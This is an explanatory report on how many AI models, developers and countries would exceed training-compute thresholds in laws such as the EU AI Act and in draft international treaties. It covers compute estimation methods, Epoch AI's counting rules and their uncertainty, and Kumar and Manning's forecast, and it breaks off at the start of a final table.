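# How many AI models, developers and countries would fall above a treaty's training-compute threshold

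## Training compute and the thresholds that have been proposed

Developers make a modern AI model by training it: computers adjust the model's internal numbers, its parameters, over and over until the model predicts its training data well. Every adjustment takes arithmetic, and the total amount of that arithmetic is the model's training compute. The unit is the floating point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Large models need so many that people write the totals as powers of ten: 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. (FLOP per second, the speed of a chip, is a different quantity, and the two are easy to confuse.)

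Several laws and most drafts of an international AI treaty contain rules that apply only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute, called the threshold. The threshold therefore determines how many models, companies and countries each rule covers, and how much checking the rule requires.

### Working out a model's training compute

There are two standard methods, which Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe for the European Commission's research service. One starts from the model and its data:

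training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a chunk of text, usually a word or part of a word. The 6 comes from two passes through the model. The forward pass, which makes the prediction, takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. The backward pass, which works out how to correct every parameter, takes about 4 more. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for those the formula counts only the active parameters.

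The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed achieved × training time

For example, the first formula gives 6 × 10^10 × (2 × 10^12), or 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, for a model with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens. A developer might train it on 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Language model training usually achieves between 20% and 60% of peak speed. At 40%, the cluster performs 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second and finishes in 300,000 seconds, or about three and a half days. An inspector who knew only the number of chips, their peak speed, the utilisation and the training time could multiply them to get the same total.

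That cluster would need about a month to reach 10^24 FLOP, more than nine months to reach 10^25, and nearly eight years to reach 10^26.

The short formula works well on real models. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100s, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% higher. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods still agree to within a factor of two when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs. That is close enough when the proposed thresholds are a factor of ten apart, though the estimate for a model near a threshold could fall on either side of it. It is harder to decide which computation to count, and when a modified model becomes a new one, than to calculate the total.

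### Why rule-makers use compute

Regulators care about what a model can do, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, would prefer to limit capabilities directly. But MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that nobody knows a model's capabilities until after training, when it might be too late to contain a dangerous one. A developer can estimate training compute in advance and report it to a regulator, because it has to commit chips and data before the run begins.

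Training compute also roughly tracks capability. Erben and colleagues present data on 231 language models in which the error in predicting text falls as training compute rises. The relationship is much weaker for performance on any single task. A compute threshold is also practical, because an outsider can check how a developer used its chips without seeing the model's design. Since compute costs money, a high threshold mostly spares small developers.

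The main weakness of compute thresholds is algorithmic progress. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and thinks the recent pace is faster. At a threefold annual fall, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP two years from now would match one that needs 9 × 10^24 today. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal paper on rules of this kind, questions whether definitions based on FLOP can last, for much the same reason. Developers can also improve an existing model a good deal with further training that adds little to its total compute. Compute is therefore a poor measure of danger. The case for using it is that it can serve as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and Erben and colleagues argue that the alternatives do this less well.

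### The lines on offer

The best-known threshold is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so could pose systemic risk. Providers of such models have extra duties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

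American rule-makers have preferred a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. California's SB 53 uses that figure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three states, California, New York and Illinois, as having enacted frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later rescinded, required developers to report models above 10^26 FLOP. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have started with the same threshold. In the dataset behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, which suggests that no model exceeded the threshold when the order and SB 1047 were written.

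The US AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule from January 2025, also used a threshold of 10^26. It regulated the export of trained models, not their training. Exporters would have needed a licence to send the weights (the trained parameters) of a closed model above the threshold to any country, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Models with openly released weights were exempt. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it.

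Most treaty proposals set lower thresholds. The most detailed, MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has three separate thresholds. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is shorter and has two. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes a much higher cap in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), supplies the figures for three more proposals: a certification scheme by Robert Trager and colleagues, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC) by Tolga Bilge, and the plan of the campaign group PauseAI.

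Others have proposed a threshold of 10^25. ControlAI, another campaign group, wants to require a licence for training above it. The think tank CFG urged governments at the Seoul AI summit to treat models at or above it as high-risk and to prohibit their open release.

| Line (FLOP) | Source | Legal status | Consequence above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti | Draft treaty | Developers must show that they follow safeguards, such as outside audits and risk assessments |
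| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues | Draft treaty | Advance report, written approval, monitoring |
| 10^23 | Scher and colleagues | Draft treaty | Ban on further training of existing models beyond this amount |
| 10^23 | TAISC | Draft treaty | Only a joint international laboratory may develop models |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | Draft treaty | Ban on training |
| 10^24 | Miotti | Draft treaty | Ban on development, possession and use |
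| 10^24 | Trager and colleagues | Proposal | Regulation under an international certification scheme |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Law, enforceable since August 2026 | Notification, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| 10^25 | PauseAI | Proposal | Evaluation results decide whether development may continue |
| 10^25 | ControlAI | Proposal | Training licence |
| 10^25 | CFG | Proposal | Regulation as high-risk, no open release |
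| 10^25 | Keep the Future Human | Proposal | Registration with a US agency |
| 2.5 × 10^25 | TAISC | Draft treaty | Ban |
| 10^26 | California SB 53 | Law | Transparency, safety framework, incident reports |
| 10^26 | US AI Diffusion Framework | Issued January 2025; rescission announced May 2025 | Export licence for closed model weights |
| 10^27 | Keep the Future Human | Proposal | Ban until an international agreement lifts it |

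The treaty drafts impose much heavier requirements than the laws do, and most of them apply from a hundredth or a thousandth of the compute. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the threshold for their ban, 10^24 FLOP, below the compute of models that already existed. DeepSeek-R1, a near-frontier Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and they estimate that between 50 and 100 models were above 10^24 by the middle of 2025. People could go on using those models but could not train them much further. MIRI argues that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, so the threshold should be well below anything that might be enough. It acknowledges that even 10^24 is risky, and that a higher threshold would be easier to enforce, since a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is far more noticeable than one of 10^24 on 1,000. MIRI estimates that a run at the threshold would cost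 only around a million dollars.

The lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP is meant to be high enough that hobbyists don't cross it by accident. Sixteen H100s running close to their full rated speed would take around a week to reach it.

Proposals also differ on whether thresholds should rise or fall over time. Miotti's treaty provides for a yearly conference in Geneva to review the thresholds, on the expectation that they will have to come down as algorithms improve. Erben and colleagues want the EU to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, because the present one catches too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Both positions are sensible given their aims. A threshold meant to stop anyone from reaching a certain level of capability has to fall over time, while one meant to keep watch on the most advanced models has to rise with them.

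### What a licensing body would do with a model above the line

Article IV of Scher and colleagues' draft gives the fullest account of what review would involve. Before starting any run above 10^22 FLOP, a government would have to send the treaty's technical body all the training code and data and an estimate of the total compute. The body's staff would get supervised access to the data, and could refuse the run if that access was inadequate. At the training site, inspectors representing the United States and China would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Both would have to agree in writing before training could begin. During the run, the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model, and could order a pause if it saw worrying capabilities or behaviour.

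Other plans are less intrusive but still demanding. Scholefield and colleagues propose audits of the model and of the developer's information security and governance, with a network of national AI safety institutes that would have the power to pause development. According to the same review, the UK's AI Security Institute has acknowledged that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. Each case would therefore depend on the judgement of experts, who are scarce.

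If a treaty requires licensing above a threshold, the number of models above it is the number of cases the treaty body must handle. If the treaty bans training above the threshold, the number is closer to a measure of how much activity the treaty would stop, and the body's work is detecting violations. In the MIRI draft, nearly all the licensing would happen between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a range that gets far less public attention than the frontier. A forecast of models above 10^24 FLOP would therefore be of little use in estimating how many inspectors the body needs.

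Under the licensing plans, though, whether the scheme works depends on how many models exceed the threshold. A regulator that can properly examine only 15 models a year but receives 200 would have to delay most of them, approve them on paperwork alone, or raise the threshold. Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and say the regulator's capacity should help determine where it is set. That capacity is hard to plan, because they forecast the number of models above 10^25 for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and across those dates the uncertainty ranges ran from a low of 25 to a high of 2,007.

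The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff on the eve of the AI Act's enforcement, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Writing for the news service MLex in April, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP within months, and noted that the Commission had not committed to changing it despite requests from experts and EU governments. An international body would face the same problem of overseeing many models, with more countries involved and, under most of the treaty drafts, a lower threshold.

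Anyone choosing between 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 therefore needs to know how many models will exceed each threshold, both in total and newly each year. They also need to know whether those models will belong to a handful of companies in the United States and China or to dozens of developers across many countries, and how much work it will take to review each model.

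## Deciding what counts as one model, and estimating its compute

The number of models above a threshold depends on how "model" is defined. Epoch AI, whose dataset supplies most of the published counts, defines it differently from the EU, and the treaty drafts differ from both. Leading developers also keep their training compute secret, so any count relies heavily on outside estimates.

### Released models or all training runs

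Epoch AI counts only publicly known models, so it misses any that developers never announce and counts others late when developers delay announcing them. It expects the very largest models to become public, but is less sure about smaller ones.

A licensing body would see more than this, because under MIRI's draft treaty governments would report every run above 10^22 FLOP before it began, including runs that later failed. The EU already has some advance reporting. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate a model's compute before the main training run starts, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This applies to models that the developer intends to put on the EU market. Models used purely for research are outside the rules, but a model that a company runs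 internally counts as being on the market if it is an essential part of a service to customers.

Spending gives some idea of how much training never leads to a release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. It also estimates that GPT-4.5, one of the models trained in that period, took 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips and 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $400 million. A later Epoch AI article, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, reports this pattern at several companies. Much of the remaining spending goes to experiments, many of them presumably too small to cross a threshold, so nobody can convert the spending directly into a number of hidden runs.

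According to Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, the largest data center at the end of 2025 could perform more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a single site could in theory do 240 training runs a year above the EU's threshold.

Even a body with full access would have to decide what counts as a separate run. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Anthropic published charts showing three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. These may or may not be three training runs. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov says he thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI keep pre-training the same model for long periods and take versions from it along the way.

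### Base models and variants

Developers rarely release a model straight after its first big training run. They train it further, often several times, and other people do the same if they can download the weights. Epoch AI counts a model separately only if it has a new training run of its own, and treats later training as part of the same model. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 therefore count as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. Epoch AI does this because there are too many variants to track, though it concedes that some of them are important in their own right.

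This rule is hard to apply consistently when developers don't say which model they built on. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has separate entries for OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but its work on OpenAI's spending presumes that OpenAI built the "o" models on GPT-4o and its smaller version. The research firm SemiAnalysis says the GPT-5 series also uses GPT-4o as its base. If both are right, a strict count of base models would treat GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5 as one model, although their abilities differ enormously. A regulator interested in what models can do would probably want to look at GPT-5 separately.

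In the EU, whether further training creates a new model depends on who does it. If the original developer does it, the European Commission considers the result the same model, however much compute the developer adds. The model's "lifecycle" begins with the large pre-training run and covers everything the developer does to it afterwards, so the duty to assess its risks continues throughout.

If another company modifies the model, that company becomes responsible for a new model when

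compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used for the original model

This is an indicative test, not a strict legal limit. For Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the cutoff is about 1.3 × 10^25. That is more than Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Pangu Ultra, a large model from Huawei. If the modifier cannot find or estimate the original model's compute, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. The Commission made the test relative to the original model's compute because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. It expects few modifications to meet the test at present and more in future.

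Epoch AI's May 2025 report, published before the final guidelines, describes the one-third rule as if it applied to any modification. Anyone who relied on its footnote would expect a large developer's model to count as new under EU rules each time the developer did a lot of further training.

The rule in *Keep the Future Human* is much stricter. Aguirre adds the compute of the original model to that of the fine-tuning, so anyone who fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B for an afternoon has a model of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This makes sense for a cap, because otherwise a developer could evade it by training in stages. It would not work for counting licence applications, because every hobbyist's variant of a large open model would be above the threshold. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by limiting the further training itself to 10^23 FLOP.

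### Which computation to add up

Pre-training is the first, general stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeded.

President Biden's executive order did not say whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold of 10^26 FLOP, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out. The EU's AI Act counts it. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024) gives three arguments for leaving it out: the research linking compute to performance used pre-training compute, fine-tuning added very little to the total, and measuring fine-tuning compute was impractical because many people fine-tune the same model.

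The second argument has since become much weaker. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that most language models used to take about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. From around September 2024, developers learned to use far more post-training compute productively, and by one estimate the amount could grow tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training in eight months. Epoch AI did not think that growth could last much longer than a year, but a rule that ignores post-training could already miss much of a model's compute. A model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 4 × 10^24 of post-training is above the EU's threshold if both count, but below it if only pre-training counts.

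Developers often use one model to write training data for another. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate this data, including any samples the developer discards, unless the data are public. It does not count the compute used to train the "parent" model that wrote the data, or the compute used for failed experiments, safety tests or the auxiliary models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

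This matters most for distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a small model on the outputs of a large model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Under the EU's rule, the small model's total is 5 × 10^24 FLOP plus the compute used to generate the data, a sum that could well be below 10^25. The rule in *Keep the Future Human* also includes the large model's training compute, so the total is above 2 × 10^26. Developers sell many such small models alongside their large ones, so the choice of rule alone could multiply the number of models above a threshold.

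Developers know how much compute they used, and the Commission accepts estimates that they believe are accurate to within 30%. Outsiders have much less information. Epoch AI's database of 3,731 models lists training compute for 1,429 and separate fine-tuning compute for only 260.

### Language models, video models and the rest

A threshold could apply to any AI model or only to those with a wide range of uses. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers only general-purpose models. As a rough test, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that only plays chess, forecasts the weather or transcribes speech is outside the rules, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP.

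The Commission first proposed 10^22 FLOP for this test, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission – Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models under the AI Act* (2025). It raised the figure to 10^23 after deciding that the smaller models among its examples were academic and non-profit research projects. Some very small models still exceed 10^23 if they train on enough data. One of the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train because it used 36 trillion tokens.

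Including non-language models changed the count only modestly at 10^25 in mid-2025. Epoch AI found three video models that it believed were above that threshold: OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3. It also looked for image, audio, biology and game-playing models of that size and found none.

### Stock and flow

The stock is the number of models that have ever crossed the threshold, and the flow is the number that cross it in a year. By Epoch AI's count, the stock above 10^25 FLOP was about 33 in mid-2025. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives a flow of roughly two a month during 2024, or about 24 a year.

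A body that approves training runs in advance needs to know the flow of new models, while one that enforces continuing duties, as the EU does, needs to know how much of the stock is still in use. The full stock includes retired models, so GPT-4 will always count towards the stock above 10^25, even when no one uses it. People often quote the stock in debates about licensing, which makes the yearly work look larger than it is.

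### What the notable-model counts leave out

Epoch AI's projections cover notable models. A model qualifies if it advanced the state of the art, has over 1,000 citations, has over a million monthly users, mattered historically or cost more than a million dollars to develop. The projections also rely on models for which there is a compute estimate. These filters remove most of the models at 10^23 FLOP, on the figures that Epoch AI gave in May 2025:

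| Models above 10^23 FLOP | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All that Epoch AI had identified as likely | At least 324 | 100% |
| Notable | 156 | 48% |
| Notable, with a compute estimate | 84 | 26% |

A regulator with a threshold of 10^23 would therefore have had to deal with about four times as many models as the dataset behind the projections contained. The true number could be higher or lower than 324. Epoch AI calls that figure a minimum, but The Stack, a technology news site, reported a similar total from Epoch AI as at least 201 identified models and another 126 that were possibly above the threshold. By late 2026, the database had 521 models that were or might have been above the threshold.

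The undercount is smaller near the frontier. A very large model qualifies as notable immediately because of its cost, and usually its performance, while a small one may take years to qualify by reaching 1,000 citations. Epoch AI warns that its projections could be too low by a factor of four or more for models two to three orders of magnitude below the largest run. The 10^24 FLOP threshold in several treaty drafts was in that range in mid-2025, when the largest run was Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The undercount at 10^24 may have been smaller than the warning suggests, because a run of that size costs around a million dollars and most models above the threshold should qualify on cost. At 10^26 FLOP, the notability filter should hardly matter, and the main problem is estimating the compute.

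### How Epoch AI estimates undisclosed compute

If a developer publishes a figure, Epoch AI uses it. Otherwise it has three methods, which it sets out in Epoch AI's *Estimation*.

Its first choice is to count operations from the model's parameters and data, which needs no guess about how efficiently the chips ran.

The second method multiplies chips, speed, utilisation and time. OpenAI, for example, said that it trained iGPT-L, an image model from 2020, for roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning 2,500 days' work by one Nvidia V100 chip. Epoch AI assumed a number format that gives the V100 a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and guessed that training achieved 30% of it:

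2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Wrong assumptions could change a compute estimate by a factor of two or more. The problem is worse for reinforcement learning, because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts at tasks. In recent work, Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning.

The last resort is to estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores. Epoch AI collected scores on standard benchmarks for models whose compute it knew, and fitted an S-shaped curve relating score to compute for each benchmark. For a model whose compute was unknown, it used each curve to find the compute that matched the model's score, then took the median across all the available benchmarks. Because newer models get better scores from the same compute, it fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient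 as Meta's Llama 3 family. It did not use the method for reasoning models such as o1, which also use a lot of compute while answering.

To check the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute one at a time, or a family at a time, and estimated them from the rest. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Some of the individual results:

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) |
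|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

A regulator using this method would have wrongly put Qwen-2.5 72B above the EU's threshold. The same error occurred with a Llama 3 model when Epoch AI left out the whole family: the estimate was 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, but the true figure was 6.3 × 10^24. The method is good enough to distinguish a model of 10^24 FLOP from one of 10^26, but often not to determine whether a model is above or below a threshold close to its actual compute.

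Epoch AI also gives each database record a confidence label. Nine times out of ten, the compute estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value for a "Confident" record, a factor of 10 for a "Likely" one, and a factor of about 30 for a "Speculative" one. The "Speculative" range spans about three orders of magnitude, which is wider than the gap between 10^24 and 10^26.

### The list of models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025

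Epoch AI applied these methods to find every publicly disclosed model above 10^25 FLOP. It reviewed all recent releases from seven companies with enough hardware, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and ByteDance, and looked more briefly at other developers. It also searched leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to exceed that threshold, and checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

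The resulting list has 33 models and ends in mid-2025. Epoch AI gives numerical compute estimates for 25 of them, and labels only nine of those estimates as high-precision. It included the other eight based on indirect evidence. For example, it included GPT-4.1 because the model outperformed GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then. This is fairly weak evidence, since better training methods could have produced the same improvement with less compute.

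Twelve of the 25 numerical estimates exceed the threshold by no more than a factor of 2.2, which is the average error of the benchmark method. Inflection-2.5 is particularly marginal. Its developer said that it used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI instead entered 1.0 × 10^25, the amount the developer had reported for Inflection-2, because Inflection-2.5 performed better than that model.

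Epoch AI names a further 22 models that it believes were below 10^25 but could not confidently rule out. Some of the 33 may also have been below 10^25, so the two figures do not establish a minimum of 33 and a maximum of 55.

### Working out the chance that a model is above the line

It is possible to do better than sorting every model into "above" or "below". Suppose that the errors are log-normal, so that their logarithms follow a bell curve and an estimate is as likely to be double the true figure as half of it. The average error, a factor of 2.2, is 0.34 in log10 units. In a bell curve the average error is about 0.8 of the standard deviation, sigma, so sigma is 0.34 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.43. (Epoch AI's upper figure of 5.0 suggests something slightly smaller.) Then

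chance of being above the line = Φ( log10(estimate ÷ threshold) ÷ 0.43 )

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations.

The list gives an estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5. On a log10 scale, this is 0.19 below a threshold of 10^26, or 0.45 standard deviations, which gives a 33% chance that the model was above the threshold. The estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, is 0.41 standard deviations above the threshold, which gives a 66% chance. Comparing only the estimates with the threshold would put GPT-4.5 below it and Claude Opus 4 above it, but each classification would have about a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

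Adding up each model's chance of being above the threshold gives the expected number of models above it. The table shows this sum for the mid-2025 list at 10^26. The calculation treats the nine high-precision estimates as correct, which puts Grok-3 above the threshold and the other eight models below it, and applies a sigma of 0.43 to the remaining 16 estimates. That sigma understates the uncertainty in the two speculative estimates, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

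| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Chance of being above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | 0.15 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 | 0.15 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | 0.14 |
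| Eight others | 1.0 to 2.2 × 10^25 | 0.28 in total |
| **Expected count** | | **3.4** |

Only two of the estimates are above 10^26, but the expected count is 3.4, because more estimates fall just below that threshold than just above it. If the errors are independent, there is about a 90% chance that the true number is between two and five. This leaves out the eight models with no numerical estimate, some of which could also be above 10^26. The same calculation at 10^25 suggests that about three of these 16 models were really below the EU's threshold.

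Better evidence about a model can greatly change its estimated chance of being above the threshold. Epoch AI's listed figure for GPT-4.5 appears to come from benchmark scores, but Epoch AI says elsewhere that it knows more about the chips and training time. Assuming 30% utilisation, its ranges for those give 9 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP, with a middle value of about 2 × 10^26. On that evidence, GPT-4.5 was probably above the threshold after all.

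The assumption of independent errors is the weakest part of the calculation. Estimators share methods and sources, so they can easily all be wrong in the same direction. The expected count falls from 3.4 to 1.9 if the 16 uncertain estimates are all twice their true values, and rises to 6.0 if they are all half. Checking more models by the same method would not reveal a shared error.

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind the company's models, and that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That total includes post-training, as backslashN notes. Nesov, who had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the initial training of the Opus 4 series, responded by reworking the estimate with about a quarter of the compute. The disclosure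 doesn't settle the figure for Claude Opus 4, which came out in 2025, but it is a reason to put the chance that the model exceeded 10^26 FLOP below 66%.

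## Projecting from the world's total training compute: Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each threshold by the end of each year through 2028. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26. They estimate how much compute the world will use for training, then divide it among models of different sizes. They chose this method because total training compute limits the number of large models, and because they think it is fairly easy to forecast. They also considered fitting a standard curve to the sizes of past models and drawing future models from it, but it was unclear which curve, if any, fits the data.

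The historical data come from Epoch AI's database of notable models and cover 2017 to 2023. The period starts with the arrival of the Transformer, the design behind most of today's leading models. Kumar and Manning left out 2024 because the database seemed to be missing many of that year's smaller models.

### From total compute to individual models

Kumar and Manning assume that the total compute used for AI, including both training and running models, grows about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of two growth rates. The first, with a weight of one quarter, is 6.3-fold, the yearly growth in the total training compute of notable models from 2017 to 2023. The second, with a weight of three quarters, is 3.4-fold, which comes from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario. Kumar and Manning say the weights are subjective. They run the simulation 1,000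 times, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the growth rate.

They then assume that 40% of this compute goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to other uses, such as serving users and running experiments. These percentages also come from Dean, who expects the training share to fall to 20% by the end of 2027. Kumar and Manning thought that was too fast a drop and kept 30% for 2028.

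To divide the training compute among models, they use a pattern in the historical data. Let m be a model's size as a fraction of the year's largest run, where "size" means training compute. The fraction of the year's training compute that goes to models of size m or smaller is then roughly

A(m) = m^k

The exponent k controls how much of the compute goes to the biggest models. If k is 1, models up to half the size of the largest run receive half of the compute, and models up to a tenth of its size receive a tenth. Each tenfold band of model sizes gets 10^k times as much compute as the band below it. Historical values of k lie between about 0.9 and 1.1, so the simulation draws k uniformly from that range. Each band therefore gets about 8 to 12.6 times as much compute as the one below it.

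In 2023 the largest run was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and all the models in the data took 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP between them. The paper divides that total as follows:

| Size of model (FLOP) | Compute allocated (FLOP) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^25 | 1.22 × 10^26 | 90% |
| 5 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^24 | 1.16 × 10^25 | 8.6% |
| 5 × 10^22 to 5 × 10^23 | 1.36 × 10^24 | 1.0% |
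| 5 × 10^21 to 5 × 10^22 | 1.43 × 10^23 | 0.11% |
| 5 × 10^20 to 5 × 10^21 | 1.51 × 10^22 | 0.011% |

(The paper prints the last three shares a hundred times too small, apparently because it put percent signs on plain fractions. The compute figures are consistent with the shares above.)

Because A(m) uses relative sizes, the forecast also needs the size of the largest run. Kumar and Manning get it from the largest model share, which is the largest run's compute as a fraction of all the compute used to train released models that year. The share was 37% for Gemini Ultra, 46% for GPT-3 in 2020, and 15% for Google's Minerva 540B in 2022. It was 78% for ResNet-101 in 2018, which Kumar and Manning treat as an outlier.

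The largest model share measures how concentrated frontier training is. If the largest run takes 50% of the year's compute, at most two developers can train a model of that size, compared with 20 if it takes 5%. For 2025 to 2028, the simulation draws the share from a log-normal distribution between 0.05 and 0.5, centred on 0.158, the geometric mean of those limits. The distribution favours low values because Kumar and Manning expect more companies to train at the frontier, as xAI, Inflection and Mistral had begun to do.

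The simulation then fills each size band with randomly chosen models until they have used up the band's compute.

### A formula for the yearly count

The paper gives only simulation results, but when k is 1, its assumptions imply a short formula that makes the forecast much easier to check.

Call the year's total training compute C and the largest run M. When k is 1, equal ranges of size receive equal amounts of compute, so a narrow range from s to s + ds receives C × ds ÷ M. Each run in that range costs s, so the range contains C × ds ÷ (M × s) runs. Adding these up from the threshold T to the largest run gives (C ÷ M) × ln(M ÷ T), where ln is the natural logarithm. C ÷ M is 1 divided by the largest model share, so

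new models above T in a year = (1 ÷ largest model share) × ln(largest run ÷ T)

The largest run in 2023 used five times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and 1 ÷ 0.37 is 2.7, so the formula gives 2.7 × ln 5, or 4.3, models above 10^25. The data contain four. Above 10^24, the formula gives 10.6 and the data contain 11. It undercounts at 10^23, far below the largest run, giving 17 models where the data contain 25.

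The central share of 0.158 gives 1 ÷ 0.158 = 6.3, so every factor of ten in size contains 6.3 × ln 10, or about 15, new models a year. Kumar and Manning's own medians are 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run.

The formula also reproduces their yearly counts. The table below starts from the 2023 total of 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP and multiplies it by 4.1 every year. It also cuts the total by a quarter in 2027, because the training share falls from 40% to 30%. The "published" rows are the differences between the paper's successive year-end medians.

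| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
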